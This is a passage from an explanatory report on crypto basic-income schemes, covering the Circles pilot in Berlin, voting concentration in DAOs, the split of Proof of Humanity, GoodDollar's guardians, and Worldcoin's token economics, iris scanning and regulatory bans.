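People who worked on the project gave more practical reasons. One said that the businesses were already fragile and that most were under financial pressure. Four interviewees said that shops had to pay their bills in euros. A team member said it was hard to find businesses that could supply one another, because each needed something different. The first speaker now thinks the cooperative should have rewarded shops for spending tokens and recruited a whole chain of businesses, from farmers and drivers to supermarkets and restaurants.

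These explanations are mostly compatible. A bicycle shop that can't use Circles to pay rent, wages or parts suppliers will ask for euros, whether the reason is the structure of capitalism or the lack of a parts supplier in the scheme. The proposed remedies differ more. The researchers want a new economic model, while the staff would have been content with a better choice of shops.

Developers also reported that the software struggled to find chains of trust as the network grew, that blockchain data arrived late, and that replacing a faulty smart contract meant moving everyone's balance to a new one. These problems probably put off customers and shops, but they do not explain the 90%, because the shops were able to send tokens to the cooperative and chose to do that instead of spending them.

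The evidence from Berlin is thin. The case study rests on 13 interviews, with six people from participating businesses, four members of the cooperative and three developers. One researcher conducted them in September 2023, while the programme was still running, and interviewed no ordinary customers. The report of price rises comes from one interviewee. The case study also favours the cooperative model it recommends, and it takes the 90% figure from an earlier paper by three of the people who later carried out the survey.

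For that survey, Longo and colleagues questioned 25 people in October and November 2023. Most had joined because they shared the project's ideals, and some said the currency had helped them make new business connections. But some of the survey's authors worked on Circles, and answers from 25 committed participants cannot show whether other Berliners would have used the currency. Neither study compares the subsidised shops with similar unsubsidised ones, so it is unclear how many would have accepted Circles without the euros.

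### What the next version of Circles changed

After the pilot, the team behind the Gnosis Chain worked on a second version, Circles 2.0. Its main change is support for group currencies, which let a cooperative, neighbourhood or business network combine its members' personal tokens into one shared token. A shop then has to trust one group instead of hundreds of individuals. The plans also included a simpler wallet, a way to reopen frozen accounts, and research on hiding members' payments and social connections from the public.

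Group tokens should make it easier for a shop to accept Circles and set a steady price. They do not solve the problem the Berlin shops reported, because a baker who accepts the group's token still needs a flour supplier and a landlord who will take it.

One interviewee suggested that the city could accept Circles for public transport or swimming pools. People who didn't join for idealistic reasons would then have something to spend the tokens on, and shops could use them to pay for their employees' travel. But the city would lose fares and entrance fees in euros, so taxpayers would fund part of the basic income.

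## Who ended up controlling the rules?

People had to decide questions that software could not, such as how fast GoodDollar should lower its reserve ratio and whether Idena should pay people according to their stakes. Most schemes left such questions to online votes in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Ordinary members can lose control of a DAO if large token holders outvote them, or if somebody builds a bloc through delegation, which lets members hand their votes to another person while keeping their tokens or membership. Whoever holds the private keys can also change the software, stop it or ignore a vote. Members who dislike the result can try to fork the project, splitting it into two versions with separate rules.

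### How few holders it takes

Most DAOs give each token one vote, according to *A workers' inquiry in Decentralised Autonomous Organisations* (Merk, Lotti and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed or held group discussions with 38 people working in DAOs, one of whom said, "I guess the people who hold the money make the final call."

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 of the richest DAOs on Ethereum as of September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Thirty-six required holders to register their tokens before voting, and on average holders had registered only 21% of the tokens. At that rate, somebody with just over a tenth of all tokens could outvote all other registered holders combined.

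Even fewer tokens are used in an actual vote. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) puts typical turnout at about 5% of the tokens in circulation. If a project has 100 million tokens in circulation and five million are used to vote, slightly more than 2.5 million are enough to win.

Some holders don't vote because their tokens are on an exchange or in a lending program. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs held more tokens than were registered to vote. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote on Uniswap decisions in 2022, a public outcry made it withdraw, and it called the registration a mistake. Lido, another large project, doesn't require registration, and Pahari and colleagues calculate that Binance holds enough Lido tokens to decide any vote.

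An attacker can also buy a majority. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attacker bought tokens on the open market, gained votes immediately and stole the project's funds. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna found that tokens tended to change hands shortly before 1,202 of 8,116 votes, or about 15%. That could mean people were buying influence, though some of this may have been ordinary trading ahead of important news.

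Some DAOs prevent sudden purchases by making voters lock up their tokens, and none of those in the sample had been attacked this way. But the lock can last up to four years, so many holders give their tokens to a service that locks them, pays out the income and keeps the votes. One such service, Convex, controlled 53% of the votes at Curve, a currency exchange, and another controlled 65% at Balancer. Such a lock would suit a basic income badly, because the members who most need to spend their tokens would have to give up their votes.

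Delegation was supposed to help by letting busy people pass their votes to those who follow the issues. In a fifth of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, delegation noticeably increased concentration, with the ten largest delegates holding at least five percentage points more of the vote than the ten largest direct voters. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the difference was 19.5 points.

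Even when votes start out widely spread, people may not have time to use them. Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, studied 136 DAOs between 2020 and 2022. In the median quarter, three voters cast 89% of the votes. Participation rose roughly in step with the number of proposals up to about nine a quarter, then only about half as fast. Tchuente suggests that people cannot keep up with the reading, but warns that the figures do not prove this, because quarters with many proposals may also be quarters with disputes.

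*Democracy for DAOs* (2025), however, reports steady or rising participation in DAOs built on SNS, a system on the Internet Computer blockchain. Nearly all of these measurements come from projects with large treasuries, many of them financial, which may not resemble a basic-income scheme. Proof of Humanity, the register whose members received the UBI token, is a more direct test because it gave every person one vote.

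### Proof of Humanity's two founders

The register came from both Kleros, the online dispute-settlement project that built the software, and Democracy Earth, Santiago Siri's organisation, which was behind the UBI token. They never quite agreed about whose project it was. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, described Proof of Humanity as something Democracy Earth was developing. Clément Lesaege, a co-founder of Kleros, later protested at a conference when somebody introduced Siri as the person who had launched it.

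Kleros and Democracy Earth opened the DAO together in 2021, a couple of months after the register opened. Kleros' *Democracy Awakens*, written with Paula Berman of Democracy Earth, promised that every member would have the same voting power regardless of wealth or status. Members could change the joining deposit, how many vouchers a newcomer needed and how fast the software issued UBI. They also controlled four million UBI tokens.

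Voting took place on Snapshot, a website that collects signed votes without charging blockchain fees. A vote there does not change any software by itself. After a proposal passed, anyone could put down a deposit and submit a list of the transactions needed to carry it out. A program called the Kleros Governor executed the list unless somebody successfully challenged it in the Kleros court. Kleros, one of the two founding organisations, had built the register, the program that enforced votes and the court that heard disputes about them.

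In August 2021 members voted to take the basic income out of this system. *HIP-22* (santisiri, RustyTheGamer and colleagues, 2021) created a separate DAO for the UBI token. (HIP stands for Humanity Improvement Proposal, and many authors signed with their online names.) Its voters had to be on the register, but their votes depended on how much UBI they held:

votes = √(tokens held)

Siri and Lesaege both signed the proposal, which argued that voting rights would give people a reason to keep the token and so support its price. It also moved two million of the four million UBI tokens to the new DAO. It passed by 148 votes to 1 when the register had at least 5,000 members, so no more than 3% of them voted.

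The square root was meant to restrain large holders. A member who had kept a full year of payments, 8,760 tokens, would have 94 votes. Somebody with 500,000 tokens, 57 times as many, would have 707 votes, about 7.5 times as many. Without a register, a large holder could gain votes by splitting tokens among accounts, as under Idena's stake formula. For example, 10,000 tokens would give 100 votes in one account, 1,000 votes across 100 accounts and 10,000 votes across 10,000 accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* raises this objection to such formulas in general, and Proof of Humanity's identity checks were a sensible answer to it.

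But the new rule was hard on the people the income was for. A member who sold every token to buy food had no votes on the basic income, while one who could afford to save gained influence every month. The proposal relied on equal payments to protect equality, but that would have worked only if members sold equal shares of their tokens.

### The votes from Hpa-An

The remaining DAO, which governed the register, kept one vote per person. Members also elected the five-person Proof of Humanity Mission Board, which included Siri and Lesaege. According to the board's *Special binding Mission Board Ratification*, it could interpret the rules, fill in details that a proposal had left out and settle disputes.

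The founders soon quarrelled over control of the voting page. Siri restricted who could post proposals, later explaining that spam had made the page unusable. Lesaege replied that Siri had used administrator powers to impose a rule that members had rejected. In December 2021, Lesaege's *HIP-34 Snapshot Proposers* won approval. It lengthened the list of people who could post and gave them no discretion to censor. Lesaege also took down a poll that had no option to vote against, and opponents complained.

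The worst dispute began in 2022, when a group of people from Myanmar joined the register and delegated their votes to Lesaege. Siri said that more than 50 new profiles had delegated to him almost as soon as they were created, and Lesaege had gained 23 delegations in one day. The board voted 3–2 to suspend delegation, and Siri's side switched it off on the voting page.

Both sides set out their positions in two forum discussions, *Delegations Suspended* and *HIP–XX*, a draft proposal to abolish the board. Siri said that members had never approved delegation, which had been on since the first day, and that a vote about delegation would be unfair if delegates could cast the votes delegated to them. Siri accused Lesaege of clientelism, collecting votes from people who depend on a patron, but not of paying anyone. Siri said Argentines knew clientelism too well. Siri had signed up people from Argentine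 slums and considered it unethical to suggest that they delegate to the person who had recruited them.

Lesaege called the suspension an attempted coup, arguing that the board could protect the voting page but had no right to change how people voted. He admitted encouraging newcomers to delegate, as other projects' sign-up pages do, but denied recommending himself. Many of the newcomers were relatives or acquaintances of his partner's family and chose the only delegate they knew. He said he had tried to spread the votes more widely, and asked why anyone farming votes would have sent them all to a public address under his own name.

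One Burmese member supported this account. The first recruits came mostly from one town, Hpa-An, and knew Lesaege or a friend of his, so they were likely to choose him even after seeing a list of other delegates. This member found it patronising and racist to assume that people from a poor country could not decide for themselves. Another member compared the suspension to Myanmar's 2021 military coup, when the army also rejected an election result.

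Blockchain records confirm when the accounts delegated, which is the strongest part of Siri's case, but they do not show what the owners understood. Nobody produced evidence of payment or coercion, and no rule forbade campaigning among friends. Still, a recruiter who explains the system to newcomers in their own language has great influence over them, even without intending to. Votes on Snapshot were also public, so a patron could check how people voted.

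Siri backed down after talking to two other members, and conceded that the board should not be able to change the voting rules. Lesaege thought Siri had given way because the Kleros Governor was unlikely to carry out decisions from an altered voting page. If so, one founder's advantage in enforcement outweighed the other's control of the voting page, and the members did not decide the outcome.

The next attempt to limit delegates did go to the members. *HIP-63 Quadratic Delegations on the DAO Snapshot* (berty.eth, avilches.eth and colleagues, 2022) proposed counting only the square root of the votes a delegate received, so 100 delegations would be worth ten votes. It won its second-stage vote by 255 to 201 in September 2022, and members later adopted it. The rule weakened large blocs, but it also left each person who delegated to a popular member with only a fraction of a vote. A hundred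 people who split their delegations equally among ten delegates would have about 32 votes between them, compared with ten if they all chose the same delegate.

### A split that only one side completed

By autumn the founders could not work together. In October, *HIP-72* (ludoviko.eth, v4len.eth and colleagues, 2022) proposed removing Lesaege from the board and from the administration of the voting page. It accused him, among other things, of obstructing proposals and of seeking votes through 438 accounts, fewer than a third of them registered or active. Lesaege replied that the accusations were old and lacked evidence. He and Siri also contradicted each other about a confrontation at an Ethereum conference that month, and each accused the other of misconduct.

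*HIP-74* (clesaege.eth, santi.eth and Andrei, 2022), which the two rivals had already written with a third member, proposed a "peaceful fork". Kleros's supporters would get a version called Proof of Humanity Origin, and the UBI supporters one called Open Proof of Humanity. Both versions would recognise people already on the register, and each would receive half of the treasury and take on half of any unpaid bills. To stop either side from blocking the other, each member would vote on only one of the two new constitutions. The fork would go ahead only if both constitutions won more approvals than rejections.

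In November 2022, members approved the plan to split the project in two. An opinion poll had shown two distinct groups, one of which cared more about governance, the basic income and cheaper registration. Some members disliked the idea, and one argued that any project open to everyone would attract people who disagreed, so both new projects would eventually face the same problem.

Some of the project's main chat groups were outside the treasury and could not be divided. Lesaege owned one and Siri owned another, and one participant pointed out that the DAO could not seize what belonged to individuals. The two sides also had unequal capacity to develop the software. Kleros, whose cooperative had a full-time developer working on it, offered to install the new version for both sides as long as Open Proof of Humanity wanted no changes. Open Proof of Humanity had to find its own people for anything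 beyond that.

By July 2023 neither new version was running. *HIP-84* (drlorente97.eth, 2023) proposed abandoning the split, arguing that the original problems had disappeared and that there was no evidence of an Open project. It also proposed repealing the square-root rule for delegates because the rule left some of the members' votes uncounted. Less than a year earlier, drlorente97.eth had helped write that rule. The proposal won a preliminary vote by 212 to 20.8 (the fraction presumably came from the square roots), but *HIP-85*, more than a year after the fork was approved, still treated the split as unfinished and proposed a six-month deadline.

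The two sides blamed each other for the delay. In the *HIP-74* status discussion, a Kleros supporter insisted that the other side needed only a constitution and a way to enforce its votes. An Open supporter called this condescending and accused Kleros of dictating the pace. *The way forward for Proof Of Humanity (Origin)*, a 2023 post from the Kleros side, claimed that proposals that would have destroyed the register had nearly passed before the fork. It also said that the drama had driven away every promising job candidate, and that Siri seemed to have abandoned the UBI token, which was by then almost worthless.

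Only the Kleros-backed version still seemed to be active when MEDLab described the project in April 2026. According to Proof of Humanity, this version has a new register on two blockchains, a constitution and a collection of compatible older rules. Members vote on a new Snapshot page, but they still depend on a few people to carry out the results through a multisig, an account that requires signatures from several key-holders.

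Kleros kept the project because it had the code, a paid developer and enough interest to continue after the token collapsed, not because it outvoted its opponents.

### What the ethnographers found

The most thorough study of the dispute is *Proof of Humanity* (Cossar, Merk and colleagues, 2024), published by the European University Institute. The four researchers, from a project called BlockchainGov, followed the community online until the end of November 2022, read its documents, interviewed members, and revised their report after members commented on it. They concluded that the DAO lacked robust democratic institutions, and that this worsened the divisions until the project split.

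Two of the four researchers disclosed that they had worked with the rivals. Sofia Cossar had been a research collaborator at Democracy Earth and had run with Berman for the job of DAO project manager. Jamilya Kamalova belonged to Kleros's research team. One researcher from each side is better than two from the same side, and insiders probably got better access. But readers cannot check how much these ties affected the choice of interviewees, because the researchers kept the names confidential.

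A member who had criticised the project for a year agreed with the report and listed its main points on the forum. By this summary, the founders had never settled on a common vision. Members had no neutral arbitrator for disputes that involved Kleros, and they were afraid to vote against their own faction in public. Discussion was scattered across several chat groups, and too many people delegated their votes without knowing the issues. The member also complained that a small group had drafted a constitution in private. Another member asked whether delegation helped or harmed the community, a question the report had not directly answered.

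The conclusion is plausible, but the researchers were likely to reach it because they compared the DAO with liberal democracies and were bound to notice the institutions it lacked. MEDLab reaches similar conclusions, but it lists the ethnography among its sources, so it is not independent confirmation. The rival explanation is that one group wanted a register and the other an income, and no procedures would have kept them together once the token had lost its value. A single case is not enough to show which explanation is correct.

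### GoodDollar's guardians

GoodDollar's members vote with a token called GOOD, which is separate from its currency, G$. The project gives GOOD to people who claim the basic income and to people who lock up their G$, so claimants with no savings gain some influence by claiming. Its votes, too, take place on Snapshot, and a group called the guardians carries out the results.

GoodDollar's restart plan of October 2024 gave another power to the guardians who had paused the reserve after the theft of December 2023. Members had a second way of voting, in which a successful proposal would change the software directly, and the plan required the guardians to approve any such proposal. The stated reason was to prevent malicious proposals, because nobody had ever used this way of voting. The plan doesn't name the guardians or give their number.

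A voting system that few people watch is easy to attack. Pahari and colleagues describe how Indexed Finance, another project, nearly lost its treasury to a proposal that few people had noticed. Voters rejected it at the last minute, after a prominent member raised the alarm. ZKsync, a large blockchain project, also has guardians with a veto.

Giving up emergency powers can be worse than keeping them. The founders of Humanity DAO had given up most of theirs, so they could do very little when somebody attacked its smart contract.

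Pausing the reserve was prudent because the money had gone, the flaw was still there, and a week-long vote would have been too slow. The pause stopped holders from selling to the reserve, but it was public and gave the guardians nothing they could spend.

The veto is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement. An emergency lasts days, but the veto had no stated end date and would let the guardians block a proposal to replace them. They could also block an ordinary decision by not carrying it out. There is no sign that GoodDollar's guardians abused either power, and members approved the plan that replaced this one, though it is unclear whether that plan kept the veto. Even so, members could vote for restraint only as long as the guardians agreed to it, so the key-holders had control.

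A scheme can keep the protection guardians provide without giving them most of the control. A pause could end automatically after, say, 30 days unless members renew it. Guardians could delay a proposal for two weeks and publish their objections, and members would then hold a second, final vote. Members should also know who the guardians are and be able to replace them by a vote the guardians cannot block. Under these rules, GoodDollar's reserve would still have taken more than a year to reopen, because somebody had to find new money for it, but the members would have renewed the pause.

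### Why equal votes were not enough

Proof of Humanity's votes involved only a small part of its membership, which passed 17,000 registrants within two years.

| Vote | Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP-22: separate DAO for the UBI token | August 2021 | 148 | 1 |
| HIP-63: square-root delegation, second stage | September 2022 | 255 | 201 |
| HIP-84: abandon the split, first stage | July 2023 | 212 | 20.8 |

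A bloc of 55 people, about the number of profiles Siri accused Lesaege of collecting, could have reversed the result of the HIP-63 vote. If half of 17,000 members had voted, 55 votes would rarely have mattered. Equal votes therefore gave the most influence to whoever was best at recruiting, because each new member added a vote.

The workload may have helped keep people away. The project had reached 84 numbered proposals by July 2023, or about nine a quarter, and each could need up to three rounds of voting. That is close to the level at which Tchuente found participation falling behind. Lesaege complained that about 40% of proposals concerned the DAO's own governance, and blamed a culture in which too many people could block a decision.

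Members' equal votes on proposals also gave them no control over who ran the voting page, owned the chat groups or wrote the code. Siri and Lesaege each used that kind of control when they thought the other side was breaking the rules.

A constitution could have settled some of these questions before anyone had a stake in the answer. It might have specified whether delegation was allowed, barred the board from changing the voting rules, and set which rules applied while members were deciding on a change. The last provision would have helped most in 2022, when switching delegation off before the vote favoured Siri's side and leaving it on favoured Lesaege's.

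The rules would also have needed an independent judge. The Mission Board had the power to settle disputes, but the two main opponents sat on it, and the Kleros court could not be neutral in a case about Kleros. An appeal panel of people from outside both organisations, perhaps drawn by lot from the register, could have suspended the board's decision and ruled within a week. Its rulings would have had effect only if the administrators had obeyed them, so it would have needed shared control of the voting page. The panel could not have settled for the members whether the project's main purpose was to keep a register or to pay an income.

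## What happened to Worldcoin, the largest scheme?

Proof of Humanity's members never agreed on whether their project was mainly a register of people or a source of income. Worldcoin set out to be both, on a far larger scale. By July 2026 it had scanned the eyes of more than 18 million people, but its token, WLD, had lost nearly all of its peak value. The project, now called World, hopes to fund itself with fees for checking whether an online user is human.

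Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded Worldcoin with Max Novendstern and Alex Blania. Tools for Humanity, a company that Blania runs, builds the scanners and software, while the nonprofit World Foundation manages the tokens and the rules.

In *Introducing Worldcoin*, published on launch day, 24 July 2023, Blania and Altman (2023) hoped that the project would "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI". AI increases the need for proof of personhood and may also produce great wealth, and World could supply the list of people to share that wealth with. Blania and Altman did not explain how the money would get from AI companies to those people, and WLD gave holders no claim on the profits of OpenAI or anyone else.

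### How an eye scan becomes an anonymous proof

If Rosa, the phone repairer, wants to join, she installs the app and visits an Orb, a sphere about the size of a bowling ball that photographs her face and irises. The Orb checks that she is a living person and turns each iris pattern into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros. Two codes from the same eye differ in a small proportion of their digits, compared with nearly half for codes from different eyes. World compares Rosa's codes with everyone else's and accepts her if none closely matches.

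The comparison has to be extremely accurate because World checks each newcomer against everyone already registered. With 18 million people on file, World would need an error rate below one in 18 billion per comparison to wrongly reject fewer than one newcomer in 1,000. At the one in 4.2 million that GoodDollar quotes for its face scans, it would turn away about 99% of honest newcomers. This is the main argument for scanning irises, which vary much more than faces do.

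World then has to keep a record of Rosa's iris without knowing who she is. In the project's early years, users could let the company keep their images to train its software. Under a later system called Personal Custody, a signed copy of the images stays on the user's phone. World now splits each iris code into pieces held by separate organisations. If one digit of Rosa's code is 1, the software might give 58 to one organisation and −57 to another. Neither number reveals the digit, but the two add up to 1, and the organisations can work together to compare codes without reassembling them. The protection fails if they pool their pieces.

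Her phone also creates a secret number and adds a scrambled version of it to a public list. When Rosa claims a grant, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she knows the secret behind one entry on the list without revealing which one. It also calculates a tag from the secret and the app's name. If she tries to claim the same grant twice, the same tag appears and the app rejects the claim. A different app gets a different tag, so the two apps cannot tell that they share a user.

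According to a copy of an earlier white paper posted by World DAO, the project's engineers first developed this system to hand out WLD. They also stored iris codes apart from users' profiles and wallet addresses, and designed the Orb so that raw images did not have to leave it.

The proof protects privacy well, but it shows only that the phone holds a secret belonging to somebody the Orb once scanned, not that Rosa still has the phone.

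### Who was supposed to get the tokens

World capped the supply at 10 billion WLD for 15 years, after which the project's governance can choose to create up to 1.5% more a year. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) gives the division, which a company representative confirmed:

| Recipients | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "Community" | 75% | 7.5 billion |
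| Investors in Tools for Humanity | 13.5% | 1.35 billion |
| Initial development team | 9.8% | 980 million |
| Reserve | 1.7% | 170 million |

Insiders were originally going to get 20%, so the final plan moved 500 million tokens to them.

Worldcoin's fixed token supply makes it hard to pay everybody. The company planned to verify a billion people. If it gave them the whole community share in grants, each would get 7.5 WLD, worth $3 to $4 at October 2026 prices, and nothing afterwards.

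The foundation also uses WLD to pay Orb operators, software developers and business partners. According to Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol*, the foundation transferred 93.7 million WLD to Tools for Humanity for reaching several goals in 2025, including 11 million verified people using the app each month. At October 2026 prices of 40 to 56 cents, those tokens are worth $37 million to $52 million.

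Only 143 million tokens, 1.4% of the eventual supply, could circulate at launch. Of these, 43 million were for people who had already had their eyes scanned, and the foundation lent the other 100 million to market makers, trading firms that stand ready to buy and sell. The launch price therefore came from trading in a small share of the supply. At $2.76 each, all 10 billion tokens would nominally have been worth $27.6 billion, but nobody had offered to pay that much for them.

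Investors and staff had to wait a year before selling, and were then to receive their tokens gradually over three years. In July 2024 World extended that period to five years, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Delaying sales helped the price, but the change also showed that the project could rewrite the schedule. The foundation and a related company, World Assets, controlled the 7.22 billion tokens then left in the community pool. Fortune (2023) had described the foundation as inextricably tied to Tools for Humanity, despite plans to hand control to a wider community.

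World changed its token release schedule again in 2026. Bashir (2026), in *Worldcoin Slashes Token Unlocks by Nearly Half, Will It Impact Price?*, reported that daily releases would fall from 5.1 million to 2.9 million tokens on 24 July. The community's allocation took the largest cut, 50%, so insiders' share of newly released tokens rose.

### What the grants were worth

At launch, new users received 25 WLD for signing up, according to the market-data firm Kaiko. Somebody who sold them that day at $2.76 got $69. Smaller grants followed, and by April 2024 users could claim one every two weeks. By that July, more than six million verified people had claimed about 211 million WLD, or roughly 35 each. The table shows what that average amount was worth at different dates.

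| Date | Price of one WLD | Value of 35 WLD |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2023 | $2.76 | $97 |
| 21 December 2023 | $3.64 | $127 |
| March 2024, at the peak | $11.70 | $410 |
| Start of 2026 | About $0.51 | $18 |
| 11 April 2026 | $0.28 | $10 |
| Early June 2026 | About $0.50 | $18 |
| 24 July 2026 | $0.37 | $13 |
| Earlier in October 2026 | $0.56 | $19 |
| End of October 2026 | $0.40 | $14 |

The peak figure comes from *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions* (Miller, 2026). *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) puts the price on 20 October 2026 at around 95% below its peak, which fits the 56 cents listed by Tokenomist, a site that tracks token releases. By the end of the month, EconoTimes reported a price of about 40 cents, or 97% below the peak. As with Auroracoin, users who sold straight away did much better than those who trusted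 the project and waited. But the average user did not receive $410, because many of the 35 tokens came before or after the peak.

World's token lost 87% of its value in the three years after launch because the supply of tokens grew faster than demand. Fortune (2023) put the value of all the tokens in circulation on launch day at $296 million. Three years later, the total was about $1.31 billion, more than four times as much, but there were about 33 times as many tokens.

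The word "community" overstates ordinary users' share of the supply. Eightco, a listed company that bought WLD as an investment, holds over 283 million tokens, about 8% of those in circulation, according to a company statement carried by the Australian news agency AAP. The first six million people to claim grants had received 211 million in total.

The payments were also temporary. Blockworks' *World’s killer consumer app might be UBI* describes a year-long programme of small grants, which 12 million people had received at least once. The article compares it with an American trial that Altman helped fund, which paid people up to $1,000 a month. Stress and food insecurity fell in the trial's first year, but the improvement faded in the second and third. At the token's launch price, World's average user received a total equal to about three days of the trial's payments.

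### The turn to companies in 2026

World began 2026 short of both users and buyers. By April, its Orbs had scanned nearly 18 million people, less than 2% of the billion the company had planned for. That number had grown by about 570,000 a month since July 2024. At that rate, it would take more than 140 years to reach a billion.

The foundation raised cash by selling tokens. In March, World Assets sold about 240 million WLD to four buyers within a week for about $65 million, or around 27 cents per token. That was more than the total claimed by six million users in the first year. WLD reached a record low in early April.

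In June Tools for Humanity, which had employed more than 500 people, laid off staff on the same day that OpenAI announced it had confidentially filed to go public. Tools for Humanity told staff it was entering a new stage of its strategy but gave no detailed reason. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), citing Business Insider, adds that the head of security and the head of legal affairs and privacy had left in recent months, and that the heads of research, personnel and device development had left earlier.

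The foundation announced another sale on 24 July, of $52.5 million in tokens that the buyers cannot resell until July 2027. Pantera Capital led the purchase, and Bain Capital Crypto and Eightco took part. The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying the tokens "do not represent investment interest or rights to profits or returns". The sale brought the project's total funding to about $492.5 million, of which roughly $240 million came from selling shares in Tools for Humanity and the rest from selling WLD.

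World now wants businesses as customers. It has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), and in April it announced integrations with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta and Shopify. The Zoom product and the suite for banks became available in October. The Zoom product compares the Orb's photograph, a live selfie and the video from the call, then puts a badge on the participant's picture. World offers to set up Orbs in its clients' offices.

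A Zoom badge lets an employer confirm that the face on the screen belongs to a real, verified person. The employer doesn't care whether that person has another account somewhere, but a basic-income scheme has no use for the video and must ensure that nobody has a second account.

Torpey notes that some of the first firms lined up to try the Zoom product, including Pantera and Bain Capital, had also bought WLD, directly or through their crypto arms. They have a financial reason to want World to succeed, so their interest is weak evidence that other companies will pay. It is unclear how much any customer pays.

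### What is left of the basic income?

The foundation says it wants to support itself with fees from applications that use World ID. It has not promised to share those fees with the people it scanned, and at present there would be very little to share. Users have generated about 475 million proofs in three years, or 158 million a year. To pay 18 million people a dollar a day, World would have to charge about $41 a proof, before running costs. Paying them a dollar a month would take $1.36 a proof. Heavier use would lower these fees, but paying a dollar a day from a one-cent fee would require about 4,000 times as many proofs.

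The tokens could not fund a basic income either. If World gave all 2.9 million tokens released each day to its verified users, with nothing for staff or investors, each user would get between six and nine cents a day at October prices. The price would probably fall as users sold their tokens.

In September 2026 World launched a payments app, World Money, which handles dollar-linked tokens and gives verified users higher rewards (The Block, *World launches 'World Money' super app with stablecoins*, 2026). These rewards are closer to a loyalty scheme than a basic income. World has built the first 18 million entries of the list of people that an AI-funded income would need, but nobody has committed any AI revenue to paying them.

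### The trade in accounts

People were selling verified accounts before the token launched. In May 2023, Chinese media reported that people could buy accounts for as little as $30 from sellers in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. Worldcoin acknowledged a few hundred cases in which people had signed up for money and handed their verification to somebody else.

Buying a Worldcoin account was a reasonable bet. An account with an unclaimed sign-up grant of 25 WLD was worth $69 at the launch price, so someone who paid $30 for the account could make $39, plus any later grants. The seller had given up an iris scan, probably without knowing what the grant would be worth. In 2024, Singapore's police were investigating seven people for buying or selling Worldcoin accounts and tokens, or offering to do so.

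World's anonymity makes this trade hard to detect. The foundation can tell that no iris is registered twice, but it cannot see that a dealer has 50 phones. Early World accounts also lacked a locked stake like Idena's to discourage buyers.

In September 2024 World began testing Face Auth, which compares a selfie with the Orb's photograph on the phone. A buyer with a different face should fail the check, so it helps in apps that require it. It would not stop an operator who pays people to take their own selfies, as Idena's operators paid people to solve puzzles. The fall in WLD's price has probably discouraged the trade as much as Face Auth has, since 25 WLD was worth only $10 to $14 in October 2026.

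### What regulators objected to

Kenya was an early favourite for sign-ups, and crowds queued in Nairobi when the token launched. The government suspended the scans within ten days. Other authorities followed:

| Place | Date | Action | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | August 2023 | Suspended sign-ups | Security and data protection |
| Spain | March 2024 | Temporary ban | Poor information, scans of minors, no way to withdraw consent |
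| Portugal | March 2024 | Temporary ban | Similar complaints |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Order to stop scanning | "Unnecessary and excessive" collection |
| South Korea | September 2024 | Fine of about 1.1 billion won | Users not properly told how the project used their data |
| Bavaria, Germany | December 2024 | Order to provide for deletion | No adequate legal basis for some stored iris data |
| Brazil | January 2025 | Ban on paying for scans | Payment could distort consent |
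| Indonesia | May 2025 | Suspension | Local operator not properly registered |
| Kenya | May 2025 | Court order to delete data | Consent obtained by inducement |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Order to stop | "Undue influence" from tokens |

The objections differed. Indonesia's was about registration, which a company can fix with paperwork. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner objected to how much data the project collected, and presumably would have done so even if nobody had been paid. Brazil, Kenya's High Court and the Philippines objected to paying people for a scan, which is the core of the project.

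The Spanish and Portuguese bans expired after a few months. But World promised Spain not to resume scanning until the year ended or the Bavarian regulator, which leads the case for the European Union, had ruled. World appealed against the Bavarian decision. It is unclear whether the Brazilian, Indonesian and Philippine orders are still in force in late 2026.

World has answered the privacy complaints in more detail than other complaints. It says its system proves that each user is unique without revealing who they are, and in the Bavarian case it argued that split iris codes are anonymous and so no longer personal data. Tiago Sada, its chief product officer, told Fortune that people understand they don't have to give their photos to Altman or anyone at World, and pointed to the published code. The code is good evidence of how the present system should work, but outsiders cannot use it to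 check what happened to images collected earlier or whether every Orb runs the same software.

The foundation has tended to describe pauses in scanning as part of the plan. When scanning stopped in France, Brazil and India in 2023, it told Fortune (2023) that the French and Brazilian services had been limited-time previews and that it was developing a safer process for India. The foundation also says people should use the WLD token within World's network, not hold it for a return. That is a fair warning to investors, but it doesn't help people who accepted the token as payment for a scan.

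### Can payment for a scan be free consent?

Consent can be valid even when people are paid for it. People take unpleasant jobs for money and volunteer for paid medical trials, and a scan takes a few minutes. A Proof of Humanity member from Myanmar objected to the assumption that people in poor countries cannot decide for themselves, and that objection applies here too. If a regulator bans the payment, a poor person who would have accepted it is $69 worse off.

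The same grant puts more pressure on poorer people to accept. At the launch price, 25 WLD was worth 96 hours' pay at the median Indonesian wage that Ohlhaver and colleagues estimated for 2020 to 2022, or more than two weeks of full-time work. An American on the federal minimum wage would have earned it in less than ten hours. Someone who is behind on the rent can fully understand the consent form and still have no practical way to refuse.

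Selling iris data is also harder to undo than taking a job, because Rosa cannot change her irises if the data leaks. She would have to judge how likely a leak is over several decades, at a company that has already changed how it stores data more than once. Few people in rich countries could judge that either, but they have less reason to try.

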